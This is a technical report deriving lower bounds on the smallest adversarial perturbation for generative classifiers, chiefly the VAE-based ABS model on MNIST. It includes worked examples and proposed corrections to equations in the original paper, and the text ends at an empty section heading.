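# Estimating the Smallest Adversarial Perturbation of a Generative Classifier from Bounds on Class Likelihoods

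## What is being estimated, and a case that can be solved exactly

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. A generative classifier gets there by way of probability models: for each class it holds a model of how inputs of that class arise, and it picks the class under which the input at hand is most likely. Bayes' rule is the link between the models and the label. Write x for the input, y for a class, p(x|y) for the likelihood of x under the model of class y, and p(y) for how common the class is. Then

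p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The denominator is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class is most probable. If all classes are equally common, p(y) doesn't affect it either, and only the likelihoods matter. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) gives the example of two types of earthquake. Someone with a model of each type can check which model describes the recorded data better.

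A discriminative classifier, the usual kind in image recognition, learns the map from x to p(y|x) directly and does not model the inputs.

The classical generative classifiers are naive Bayes, which treats every pixel as independent once the class is fixed, and linear discriminant analysis, which fits a Gaussian to each class. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) points out that both do poorly on natural images. Modern versions replace the simple density with a deep neural network. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that generative classifiers have clear advantages when test data differ from training data, but that running them takes an impractical amount of computation, especially when they are built on diffusion models.

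### The smallest change that flips the decision

A slight, well-chosen change to an image can often change the label that a neural classifier gives it. For an input x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c, the minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change δ for which some other class scores at least as high as c on x + δ. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) also requires x + δ to be a legal input, which for an image means that every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Dropping this requirement cannot increase the minimum, so a safe distance derived without it remains safe with it.

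The quantity belongs to one input, one classifier and one way of measuring size. A single figure for a whole test set is therefore a mean or a median over inputs, and it depends on conventions, such as counting an image that the classifier already gets wrong as a perturbation of size zero. (Robustness has another meaning in part of the literature on generative classifiers. In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) the input stays fixed and the model's probabilities change.)

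Three measures of size recur. For images with pixels between 0 (black) and 1 (white) they come to this:

- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. A limit of 0.3 lets an attacker shift every pixel at once, each by up to 0.3.
- The L0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, counts the pixels that change, by however much.

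Most of the experiments use two small datasets. MNIST has 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, 10,000 of them for testing. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, 32 by 32 pixels, also with 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 is much harder for generative classifiers. Li and colleagues built two that scored above 98% on clean MNIST digits but below 50% on clean CIFAR-10 images, so they limited their CIFAR-10 robustness tests to distinguishing aeroplanes from frogs.

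A bound on perturbation size is meaningful only if its norm is stated, because the same change can be small in one norm and large in another. On an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, an L2 limit of 1.5 allows turning two pixels from black to white, or shifting all 784 by about 0.05. A shift of 0.3 in every pixel has an L2 length of 8.4. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, tested a network trained to withstand L-infinity changes. The median L-infinity change that fooled it was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary network. But it was less robust than the ordinary network in L0, where changing four pixels was enough to fool it, compared with nine for the ordinary network.

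### Why the minimum is rarely computable

Finding the minimum exactly means searching every direction in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Most of the theory concerns networks of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For these networks the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the network's size. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) cites an exact solver that could take hours on one input to a network with 300 hidden units. It also proves that, when perturbations are measured by the sum of absolute pixel changes, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly ln n of the minimum, where n is the number of neurons, unless P = NP.

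*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that, under a standard complexity assumption, adding random noise to the parameters of a hard instance does not make exact verification efficient. This suggests that the results above are not limited to unusual networks that nobody would train. Verification has improved in practice, but networks of more than a few million neurons remain a challenge, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). Generative classifiers add another difficulty. Even the score at a single point is usually an approximation, because it comes from an inner optimisation or an average over random noise.

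One exception is *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, in which Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used formal verification to construct adversarial examples and prove that no smaller perturbation would work. They used these examples to show that one defence, retraining on adversarial examples, increased the minimum distortion needed by a factor of 4.2.

When the minimum can't be computed exactly, researchers bound it from above and below. An attack searches for a perturbation that flips the decision, and the size of any it finds is an upper bound. A proof that no perturbation within some distance can flip the decision gives a lower bound. A poor attack finds only large perturbations, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is, while a poor proof technique certifies only a tiny distance and makes it look less robust.

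An upper bound is also easier for an outsider to check, because this only requires running the classifier on the altered image, whereas checking a lower bound means going through the proof and the software behind it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring based on this difference. The organisers generally do not know the right answer to an instance, so when two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must produce a working counterexample.

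The true minimum could lie anywhere between the bounds, which can be far apart. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), the perturbations an attack found were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified lower bounds for most MNIST networks, on a sample of ten images.

### From a score gap to a distance

The usual route to a lower bound starts from the gap between two scores. Let f_c(x) be the score of the class the classifier has picked and f_j(x) the score of a rival. The decision can flip to j only once the gap f_c − f_j has shrunk to zero. Suppose the gap can change by at most L for each unit of distance that the input moves; L is then a Lipschitz constant of the gap. Closing it takes a distance of at least

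(f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L

and the smallest such value over all rivals j is a lower bound on the perturbation. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove this for the L2, L-infinity and related norms. If L holds only within a radius R of the input, the bound cannot exceed R.

The hard part is finding a useful value for L. A value that holds over the whole input space is easy to obtain for many networks, but it tends to be so large that the resulting distance is near zero. The same researchers therefore proposed CLEVER, a method that runs on large networks. It measures the slope of the gap at random points near x and extrapolates statistically to the largest slope in the neighbourhood. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, replied that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave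 a counterexample. In it, a function rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels before passing the image to an ordinary, fragile network. The output then changes in tiny steps and is flat between them, so nearly every sampled slope is zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust, although the rounding hardly changes its fragility.

In this report, a certificate is a lower bound proved for the classifier as it actually runs, either outright or up to a stated probability of error. An estimated lower bound comes from a valid formula, but one of the numbers in the formula comes from a search that may have missed the optimum. The best-known bound for a classifier built from variational autoencoders is an estimated one, because Schott and colleagues state that it assumes their search has found a global minimum. If the search has not found one, the reported distance can be too large and overstate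 the classifier's robustness.

The condition "as it actually runs" matters because proofs usually treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. Ladner and colleagues describe inputs so close to the boundary that their label depends on the software version and the order of the arithmetic. In their 2026 competition, they put counterexamples that met the output condition only to within 0.0001 in a separate category. Rounding matters little for a margin of ordinary size, but a certificate that assumes exact arithmetic still applies to a slightly different classifier from the one that runs.

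### Likelihoods, and the scores that stand in for them

In a deep generative classifier the numbers under comparison are rarely the likelihoods themselves. The reason lies in how the models work. They explain an input x through latent variables z, quantities that the data do not contain but that the model supposes to lie behind them. For a handwritten digit these might correspond to slant or stroke width, although nobody assigns the meanings in advance. The model draws z from a simple prior distribution p(z) and then draws the image from p(x|z). The likelihood of the image adds up all the ways in which it could have arisen:

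p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

When a neural network defines p(x|z), this integral has no closed form, and direct numerical integration is infeasible unless z has very few dimensions.

The variational autoencoder, or VAE, is a way around the integral that Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. It pairs two networks. The decoder turns a latent vector into a distribution over images, p(x|z). The encoder turns an image into a distribution q(z|x) over the latent vectors that probably produced it. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral turns it into an average over q:

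log p(x) = log E_q[ p(x|z) p(z) / q(z|x) ]

Here E_q stands for the average over latent vectors drawn from q(z|x). The logarithm is a concave function, and Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Hence

log p(x) ≥ E_q[ log p(x|z) + log p(z) − log q(z|x) ]

and, after collecting the last two terms,

log p(x) ≥ E_q[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

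The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term is higher when the decoder can rebuild the image from the latent vectors. Its second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are the same. This term lowers the ELBO when the encoder's output differs from the prior. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the ELBO.

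Kingma and Welling show that log p(x) exceeds the ELBO by exactly KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) ), the divergence of the encoder's approximation from the true posterior, which is the distribution of latent vectors given the image. This gap is as intractable as the likelihood itself. The ELBO also contains a penalty, the divergence of q(z|x) from the prior, which is usually easy to compute. The two divergences are easy to confuse because both start from q(z|x), and Schott and colleagues do so in passing when they describe the penalty as a mismatch with the true posterior.

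So ELBOs can rank two classes differently from the likelihoods they bound. Suppose an image has a log-likelihood of −100 under the model of class A and −103 under that of B, and the ELBO is loose by 8 for A and by 2 for B. The ELBOs are then −108 and −105, so a classifier that compares them picks B, although A has the higher likelihood. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) warns against using the ELBO to compare models for this reason, and *Generative Frontiers* (2026) gives the same warning for models with different latent structures. A classifier with a separate VAE for each class compares ELBOs across models every time it labels an image.

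A robustness bound doesn't require a tight ELBO, because the label depends only on the class scores the classifier compares. If the score of class A stays above every other score throughout a ball around x, the label is constant in that ball, whatever the true likelihoods are. The proof must therefore be about the function the classifier evaluates, which varies between designs. Li and colleagues average over ten latent samples per class. Diffusion classifiers use as their score the ELBO of a model that learns to remove noise from images, and *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) accordingly proves its bound for the classifier's outputs. A loose ELBO can still reduce accuracy, because the classifier may assign the same wrong label throughout the ball.

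### Two Gaussian classes

In one case the scores are exact log-likelihoods and the minimal perturbation has a formula. Let each of two equally common classes be a Gaussian cloud, centred on its own mean and with the same spread σ in every direction. Let a be the distance from the input to the mean of its own class, d the distance to the rival mean, and D the distance between the two means. The log-likelihood of a spherical Gaussian is a constant minus the squared distance to the mean over 2σ², and the constant is the same for both classes. The gap between the scores is therefore

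(d² − a²) / (2σ²)

The classifier assigns the input to the nearer mean, and its decision boundary is the flat surface of points equally far from both. When the input moves, the squared terms in x cancel between d² and a², so the gap changes linearly, and it falls fastest, at a rate of D/σ² per unit of distance, along the line from the own mean towards the rival one. Dividing the gap by this rate gives the L2 distance to the boundary:

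(d² − a²) / (2D)

If a = 2, d = 4 and D = 5, the distance is (16 − 4) / 10 = 1.2. Geometry gives the same result. Measured along the line between the means, the input is 1.3 from its own mean and the boundary is 2.5 from that mean, so they are 1.2 apart.

This is the gap-over-slope rule from above, but here it gives the exact minimum, because the slope of the gap is the same everywhere and a straight move attains that slope all the way to the boundary. If the two clouds have different spreads, the squared terms no longer cancel and the boundary curves. With a neural decoder, the slope changes from place to place, so any value of L that is safe for the whole neighbourhood will be larger than the slope in most of it, which makes the bound loose.

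The distance does not depend on the spread σ. With σ = 1 the gap is 6, so the classifier's odds in favour of its label are about 400 to 1. With σ = 0.1 the gap is 600 and the odds are about 10^260 to 1, but the distance is 1.2 in both cases. A large difference in log-likelihood is therefore not evidence of robustness until we divide it by the rate at which it can shrink as the input moves.

We can work the same example in the other norms. Suppose the two means differ only in 25 pixels, which are all 0 in the own mean and all 1 in the rival mean, so that D = 5 as before. Suppose also that the input is 0.26 in each of those pixels and that the rest of its distance from the means comes from other pixels. Raising all 25 by 0.24 brings them to 0.5 and reaches the boundary. This change is minimal in both the L2 norm, where its size is 1.2, and the L-infinity norm, where its size is 0.24. An attacker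 who wants to change as few pixels as possible can raise each by at most 0.74, which brings it to the maximum value of 1. The changes must add up to 6, so the attacker needs to change at least nine pixels.

### Why people expected generative classifiers to be robust

The expectation rests on the idea that a generative model has to account for the whole input. A discriminative network can rely on any feature that separates the training classes, however faint. Schott and colleagues give the example of a model of buses, which can be used to check whether an image contains the features of a bus. They also considered images that look like noise to a person but that ordinary networks label with high confidence. A model of the inputs should give such images a low likelihood under every class.

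Li and colleagues connect the argument to what they call the "off-manifold" conjecture, which holds that natural images of a class lie close to a thin surface within the space of all possible images, and that adversarial examples lie far from it. An image's likelihood is closely related to its distance from that surface, so a classifier that compares likelihoods should resist adversarial examples. The conjecture was already in dispute when they wrote.

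The Gaussian case exposes a gap in the argument. If the input moves a distance of 10 at right angles to the line between the means, both likelihoods fall sharply, as they should for an input that resembles neither class. But a² and d² each grow by 100, so their difference is still 12 and the boundary is still 1.2 away. A low likelihood under every class is a good reason to reject an input, and Li and colleagues build detectors on that principle, but it does not increase the distance to the boundary.

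## Deriving the bound for a classifier built from variational autoencoders

In the two-Gaussian case, each class has one fixed mean, and the distance to the boundary depends only on where the input lies relative to the two means. A variational autoencoder's decoder produces a different image for every latent vector, so each class corresponds to a surface of possible images instead of a single mean. A bound of nearly the same form still holds for ABS (Analysis by Synthesis), the classifier that Schott, Rauber and colleagues built for MNIST digits in *Robust Perception through Analysis by Synthesis* (2018). The paper later appeared at the 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations, and its abstract lists bounds on robustness among the results.

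### How ABS classifies an image

ABS consists of ten variational autoencoders, one per digit, each trained only on images of its own digit. Schott and colleagues chose eight latent dimensions to reach 99% accuracy. The decoder ends in a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so its output is a valid greyscale image. The model treats that image as the mean of a Gaussian, which means it assumes a real digit is the decoder's image plus independent noise with the same spread σ in every pixel. ABS labels 99.0% of clean test digits correctly, against 99.1% for an ordinary convolutional network.

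ABS uses the encoder only in training. The encoder is a neural network that takes the image as input, so an attacker could fool it like any other. At test time, ABS instead searches separately for each digit to find the latent vector that best explains the image. In an early version, the search drew 10,000 random latent vectors per digit, kept the best one and improved it with 20 steps of gradient descent. The decoders take only latent vectors as input, so no network processes the image during classification. ABS only compares the image with the decoders' outputs, and the whole derivation depends on this.

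### The class score

Write G_k(z) for the image that the decoder of class k produces from latent vector z. The score of class k is

f_k(x) = max_z [ −KL( N(z, s²) ‖ N(0, 1) ) − ‖G_k(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) ] + C

N(z, s²) is a Gaussian around z with a fixed width s, which stands in for the encoder's output. C is the normalising constant of the decoder's Gaussian. The KL divergence between these two Gaussians equals ½‖z‖² plus a number that depends only on s and on the count of latent dimensions. That number is the same for every class, so it can join the constant:

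f_k(x) = C′ − min_z [ ½‖z‖² + ‖G_k(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) ]

The term ½‖z‖² is the prior penalty, which is zero at the centre of the prior and grows as the latent vector becomes less typical. The other term is the squared reconstruction error divided by 2σ². ABS picks the digit for which the sum of the two is smallest.

Up to a constant, this score is the log of the joint density of the image and its best latent vector, z. It is not strictly an ELBO, which would average the reconstruction error over latent vectors drawn around z. The difference does not affect the bound, which concerns only the scores ABS compares. ABS then turns the scores into probabilities with a modified softmax, which can also be ignored because it preserves their order.

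The derivation requires σ to be the same for every class and every latent vector. In an early description of ABS, a network sets both the means and the standard deviations. But the architecture in the paper's appendix has only one output per pixel, so it can give only the mean.

### The own class: keep the old latent vector

Suppose ABS assigns the image x to class c. Let z be the latent vector that gives class c its score on the clean image, and let a = ‖G_c(z) − x‖ be the distance from the image to its reconstruction. An attacker adds a perturbation δ of L2 length ε.

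The score of c on the perturbed image is a maximum over all latent vectors, so it is at least as high as the value at the old one:

f_c(x + δ) ≥ C′ − ½‖z‖² − ‖G_c(z) − x − δ‖² / (2σ²)

With z fixed, the reconstruction stays where it was and only the image moves. By the triangle inequality, an image that was a distance a from its reconstruction and has moved by ε is now at most a + ε away. Hence

f_c(x + δ) ≥ C′ − ½‖z‖² − (a + ε)² / (2σ²)

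The worst-case perturbation moves the input directly away from its own reconstruction. The inequality holds for any latent vector z, so with a suboptimal z the bound on the exact score is weaker but still valid.

### The rivals: assume the best for each

For a rival class j, we instead need an upper bound on its score. We can't get one by reusing the old latent vector, because the rival's best latent vector may change with the image, so the bound must hold for every latent vector.

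Schott and colleagues make two assumptions in the attacker's favour. They give the rival the smallest possible prior penalty, which is zero in the notation used here. They also let the perturbation point straight at the rival's nearest reconstruction. Let d be the smallest distance from x to any image that any rival decoder can produce. After a move of length ε, every such image is still at least d − ε away, so for ε ≤ d

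f_j(x + δ) ≤ C′ − (d − ε)² / (2σ²)

Only one latent vector has zero penalty, and the image it produces is rarely the one nearest to x. The two assumptions therefore usually can't both hold, which makes the bound looser but keeps the inequality valid. In practice, d is found by numerical search, so the result is an estimated lower bound.

### Setting the two equal

The decision cannot flip as long as the lowest possible score of c stays above the highest possible score of every rival, that is, as long as

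½‖z‖² + (a + ε)² / (2σ²) < (d − ε)² / (2σ²)

Multiplying by 2σ² and expanding the squares gives

σ²‖z‖² + a² + 2aε + ε² < d² − 2dε + ε²

The ε² terms cancel and leave a linear condition on ε:

2(a + d)ε < d² − a² − σ²‖z‖²

Dividing by 2(a + d) gives the lower bound on the perturbation:

ε* = (d − a)/2 − σ²‖z‖² / (2(d + a))

No perturbation shorter than ε* can change the label. If the expression is negative, the bound is zero and gives no information about the image's robustness. Since ε* is never more than d/2, it always satisfies the restriction ε ≤ d. Schott and colleagues compute a value for each of the nine rival classes and take the minimum, but the expression grows with d, so the minimum always comes from the rival with the nearest reconstruction.

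As the image moves away from its own class's reconstruction, that class's score falls at an increasing rate, (a + ε)/σ². As the image approaches the rival's reconstruction, the rival's score rises at a decreasing rate, (d − ε)/σ². The cancellation occurs because these two rates always add up to (a + d)/σ². The bound is therefore again a gap divided by a slope, with L = (a + d)/σ². Here, unusually, L is easy to compute and does not grow rapidly with the size of the network.

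The formula for L is the same however sharply the decoder's output changes with the latent vector, which is unusual. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2021) bounds the change to an input needed to alter a VAE's reconstruction by more than a set amount. Those bounds depend on the Lipschitz constants of both encoder and decoder, and the method has to control these constants in training. There, the image passes through both networks to produce the reconstruction, whereas in ABS it passes through neither. Instead, ABS has to search the latent space of every class for every image.

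### A worked example

Take the distances from the Gaussian example, a = 2 and d = 4, and add a latent vector with ‖z‖² = 8, which is the average for a draw from an eight-dimensional prior. Let σ² = 0.5, so that 2σ² = 1 and the reconstruction term is just the squared distance. Then

ε* = (4 − 2)/2 − (0.5 × 8)/(2 × 6) = 1 − 0.333 = 0.667

We can check the value 0.667 by substituting it into the scores, leaving out the shared constant. On the clean image, the image's own class scores −4 − 4 = −8 and no rival can score above −16. After a perturbation of 0.667, the own class scores at least −4 − 2.667² = −11.11, which equals the most a rival can score, −3.333² = −11.11.

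Without the prior term the bound would be 1.0, so assuming that the rival has no penalty reduces it by a third. The loss is smaller when σ is small. With σ² = 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, the bound is 0.933. On a real model the other numbers would change too, because a smaller σ also shifts the search towards closer reconstructions and away from typical latent vectors. The loss is largest for images that lie almost as close to a rival as to their own class. With d = 2.5 instead of 4, d² − a² is only 2.25, less than the 4 subtracted for the prior term, so the bound is zero even if ABS labels the image correctly.

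### The formula as printed

This expression differs from equation 8 in Schott et al. Equation 8 should follow from setting the lower bound on the class's own score (equation 6) equal to the upper bound on the rivals' scores (equation 7), but the printed version has d where it should have d², gives the prior term the wrong sign, and omits the factor 2σ².

In the paper's terms, with KL(z) for the divergence at latent vector z and d_j for the distance to rival j, equations 6 and 7 lead to

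ε = min over j of max{ 0, [ d_j² − a² − 2σ²( KL(z) − KL(0) ) ] / ( 2(d_j + a) ) }

Since KL(z) − KL(0) = ½‖z‖², this is the formula derived above. The correction is this report's own, so readers may want to redo the few lines of algebra before relying on it.

A check of units would have caught the missing square, because the bound is a length. A squared length divided by a length is a length, but d divided by a sum of distances is a pure number. Rescaling the pixels from 0–1 to 0–255 would multiply every distance by 255 but leave that number unchanged. The reversed sign matters more, because it overstates robustness. On its own it turns the worked example into (16 − 4 + 4)/12 = 1.33, twice the correct value, and it makes an image seem more robust the less typical its latent vector is. The missing factor equals 1 in the example, but with σ² = 0.1, omitting it would make the prior term five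 times too large.

A smaller error is that equation 6 adds the constant C to a score that already contains it. For 784 pixels and σ² = 0.5, C is about −449, and adding it twice on the own class's side would push the bound in the example to zero. The derivation in the appendix makes it clear enough that only one C belongs there. None of this proves that the robustness values in the paper are wrong, since they were computed in code and not from the printed equation.

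### Half the gap in distance

Without the prior term, the bound is (d − a)/2, where d is the distance from the image to the nearest rival reconstruction and a is the distance to the reconstruction from its own class. When an image moves by ε, its distance to any fixed set of points changes by at most ε. In the worst case, a grows by ε while d shrinks by ε, so d − a shrinks by 2ε. A classifier that gives each image the label of its nearest stored example has the same guarantee for the same reason.

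The expression is also the two-Gaussian distance in disguise. For two fixed means a distance D apart, the distance to the boundary was (d² − a²)/(2D). The ABS bound does not use the distance between the two reconstructions, so it has to assume the worst one. By the triangle inequality D is at most a + d, and

(d² − a²) / (2(a + d)) = (d − a)/2

How much this loosens the bound depends on the geometry. In the table, a = 2 and d = 4 are fixed while the positions of the two reconstructions vary. The prior penalties are equal, so they cancel.

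| Where the points lie | D | Exact L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Image between the two reconstructions, all on one line | 6 | 1.0 |
| The example from the Gaussian case | 5 | 1.2 |
| Right angle at the image | 4.47 | 1.34 |
| Right angle at the own reconstruction | 3.46 | 1.73 |
| Own reconstruction between image and rival, all on one line | 2 | 3.0 |

The bound is 1.0 in every row. It is exact in the top row, where moving away from the own class's reconstruction is the same as moving towards the rival class's. In the other rows, the attacker can't do both at the maximum rate.

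Real digits are probably closer to the middle of the table than to the top. A handwritten digit has small irregularities that neither decoder reproduces, and these contribute to both reconstruction errors. If they account for all of the error from the decoder for the digit's own class, the right angle is at that decoder's reconstruction and the true distance is 1.73. This is a geometric argument, not a measurement on ABS.

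Freezing the own class's latent vector also loosens the bound. If the own decoder could follow the perturbed image and keep its error at 2, the rival's error would have to fall from 4 to 2, and even a perturbation aimed straight at the rival would need a length of 2 instead of 1.

Still, no formula can give a tighter bound without more information about the decoders than a, d, ‖z‖ and σ. The decision in the worked example does flip at 0.667 if the predicted class's decoder gives a useless reconstruction for every latent vector other than z, and the rival's nearest image comes from the latent vector zero and lies on the exact opposite side of the input from the predicted class's reconstruction.

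### Using one perturbation for both classes

Schott and colleagues remark that using the same δ in both halves of the argument might tighten the bound, but they do not work this out. The derivation takes only a few lines, and the result below is again this report's own.

Keep the own latent vector z fixed as before, and compare it with one particular latent vector w of rival j. Subtracting the two scores at x + δ and multiplying by 2σ² gives

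‖G_j(w) − x‖² − a² + σ²(‖w‖² − ‖z‖²) − 2 δ·(G_j(w) − G_c(z))

The ‖δ‖² terms have cancelled and the rest is linear in δ. The difference falls fastest when δ points from the own reconstruction towards the rival one, so it stays positive for every perturbation shorter than

[ ‖G_j(w) − x‖² − a² + σ²(‖w‖² − ‖z‖²) ] / ( 2‖G_j(w) − G_c(z)‖ )

The smallest value of this ratio over all rivals and all w is a lower bound on the perturbation. It is never smaller than the corrected ABS bound, because it uses the rival's actual penalty and the actual separation in place of their worst cases. If the nearest rival reconstruction in the worked example also has ‖w‖² = 8 and there is a right angle at the image, that pair of latent vectors contributes 1.34 where the simpler formula gives 0.667. (Another w may give a lower ratio, so 1.34 is not yet the bound.)

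The ratio is also positive whenever the image's own class has the strictly highest score, because the numerator is 2σ² times the difference in scores on the clean image. It therefore stays above zero even for the borderline images where the simpler bound gives no guarantee. Finding the smallest ratio still requires searching the latent space of each rival class, as finding d does, and stopping the search too early overstates the distance in the same way.

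### The L-infinity bound

If the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, the strategy is the same, but the worst case has to be worked out pixel by pixel. Write r_i for the difference between the own reconstruction and the image at pixel i. The attacker can always push the pixel away from the reconstruction, so the squared error there grows from r_i² to at most (|r_i| + ε)². For a rival the attacker pushes each pixel towards the reconstruction. A pixel that differs by less than ε then matches exactly, and any other keeps an error of its old difference minus ε. The label is safe as long as

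σ²‖z‖² + Σ_i (|r_i| + ε)² < min over j and w of Σ_i max( 0, |G_j(w)_i − x_i| − ε )²

The largest such ε has no closed form. In the L2 case, a single number, d, was enough to describe the rivals at every perturbation size. Here the set of pixels that match exactly changes with ε, and the best rival latent vector may change too. Schott and colleagues therefore use a line search, in which they pick a value of ε, compute both sides, and adjust. This works because the left side rises with ε and the right side cannot rise, so they cross at most once. But each trial value needs its own search over rival latent vectors.

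The printed equations for this case need correcting too. Equation 13 in the appendix looks for the smallest value, over changes δ_i between −ε and ε, of

2δ_i r_i − δ_i²

This is a downward-opening parabola, so its minimum over an interval is at one of the endpoints. The smaller of the two endpoint values is −(2ε|r_i| + ε²), which agrees with the expansion of (|r_i| + ε)² above. The paper instead gives r_i² for pixels with |r_i| ≤ ε, which is the parabola's maximum, and ε|r_i| for the rest. For r_i = 0.5 and ε = 0.3, the correct contribution is −0.39, but the paper's formula gives +0.15.

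The error is visible even without the calculus, because neither printed case is ever negative. The attack would therefore never lower the own class's score, and the supposed lower bound could be higher than the clean image's score. Equation 13 also repeats the extra C. Equation 14, for the rival classes, has the own class's reconstruction where the rival's belongs, and its last case has "< ε" where it needs "< −ε".

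For example, suppose the true class's reconstruction matches an MNIST image exactly with z = 0. The only rival reconstruction that matters also has zero penalty and differs from the image only at 25 pixels, by 1 at each. If the true class's latent vector stays fixed, changing each of those pixels by 0.5 towards the rival makes the two classes' scores equal. With the printed equation 13 and a repaired equation 14, however, the true class's score never falls, so the rival has to match the perturbed image perfectly. The resulting "safe" distance is 1.0, the whole range from black to white.

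The corrected formula errs in the other direction. It requires 784ε² < 25(1 − ε)², which holds up to ε = 0.152. Almost all of the loss comes from the 759 pixels on which the two reconstructions agree. The formula assumes that an attacker can change these pixels to worsen their match with the image's own class while they still match the rival class perfectly. The resulting bound is still larger than the one obtained by simply converting from L2. The L2 bound here is 2.5, and a shift of ε in all 784 pixels has an L2 length of 28ε, so the conversion gives only 2.5/28, or 0.089.

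Using one δ for both classes removes the problem, since pixels on which the reconstructions agree cancel in the difference. The ratio from the previous section still applies, except that the sum of the absolute pixel differences between the two reconstructions replaces their Euclidean distance in the denominator. In the example this gives 25/(2 × 25) = 0.5. The line search over ε is no longer needed, but the search over w still is.

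### Why the formula does not carry over to Binary ABS

Schott and colleagues also test Binary ABS, a variant that uses the same trained networks but first sets each pixel to 1 if it is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. The derivation then applies to the thresholded image, so the distance has to be translated back to the original image, where the change needed to flip a pixel depends on its starting value. A pixel at 0.49 flips to 1 after a change of just over 0.01, but a pixel at 0 needs a change of just over 0.5.

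A bound for the thresholded image can be converted into one for the original image. Suppose the label is safe for all changes to the thresholded image with an L2 length below R. Flipping k pixels in that image is a change of length √k, so an attacker has to flip at least R² pixels. With R = 2.5, this means at least seven pixels. Flipping a pixel requires changing its original value by its distance from 0.5. If the original image is purely black and white, the L2 bound is therefore 0.5 × √7 = 1.32 and the L-infinity bound is 0.5. Grey pixels along the edges of a stroke lower both bounds because they are closer to 0.5.

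The larger obstacle is that Binary ABS multiplies each class score by its own weight, between 0.96 and 1.06, which Schott and colleagues chose by a search on training accuracy. With unequal weights the ε² terms no longer cancel, and finding R means solving a quadratic equation. If the weights appear in the order of the digits, 3 has a weight of 1.06 and 5 has 0.96. Take the numbers of the worked example for an image of a 3 with a 5 as its nearest rival, and leave all constants out of the scores. The condition becomes

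1.06 × [ 4 + (2 + ε)² ] < 0.96 × (4 − ε)²

and the bound falls from 0.667 to 0.574. The scores are negative, so the larger weight counts against the 3.

Omitting the constants is no longer harmless either. They cancel when the weights are equal, but with these two weights a constant of −449 would shift the comparison by about 45, and the guaranteed gap between the scores in the example is only 8. A bound for Binary ABS therefore has to use exactly the constants in the classifier's own code, including those that make no difference to plain ABS.

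## Computing the bound on a trained model, and how the computation goes wrong

The L2 formula for ABS needs the decoder's spread σ, which is a fixed setting of the model, and three numbers that depend on the image: its distance a to its own class's reconstruction, the length ‖z‖ of that reconstruction's latent vector, and its distance d to the nearest reconstruction from another class. All three come from numerical searches of latent space, where most of the possible errors in the bound arise.

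### The procedure

In the published version of ABS, Schott and colleagues start each search by evaluating 8,000 random latent vectors. They take the best one and improve it with 50 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. The bound for one test image then takes these steps:

1. Run the search for all ten digits, maximising the class score each time. The digit with the highest score is the label. If the label is wrong, record a bound of zero and go on to the next image.
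2. For the assigned digit, record a and ‖z‖².
3. For each of the nine rivals, search again, this time minimising only the distance between the image and the decoder's output. Record the smallest distance as d.
4. For each rival, compute [d² − a² − σ²‖z‖²] / (2(d + a)). Replace negative values with zero and keep the smallest of the nine.
5. Repeat for the whole test set and take the mean or the median.

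Step 3 is necessary even though step 1 has already found a latent vector for every rival. Step 1 includes the prior penalty, so it can select a more distant reconstruction with a more typical latent vector. In the running example, a = 2, ‖z‖² = 8 and σ² = 0.5. Suppose a rival can produce one image at distance 3 with ‖w‖² = 20 and another at distance 3.5 with ‖w‖² = 4. The second has the higher score, so step 1 selects it, and the formula gives 0.386 with d = 3.5. The correct distance, d = 3, gives 0.1.

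If a and z belong to the true class rather than the predicted one, the formula gives misclassified images a bound of zero, because a rival with a higher score must have a reconstruction close enough to make the numerator negative. Schott and colleagues use the true class in their L2 derivation and the predicted class in the L-infinity one. With the predicted class, a misclassified image can receive a positive bound, which has to be set to zero by hand. Omitting this correction hardly changes the mean for ABS, which misclassifies 1% of digits, but would change it noticeably for a less accurate classifier.

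### The published values

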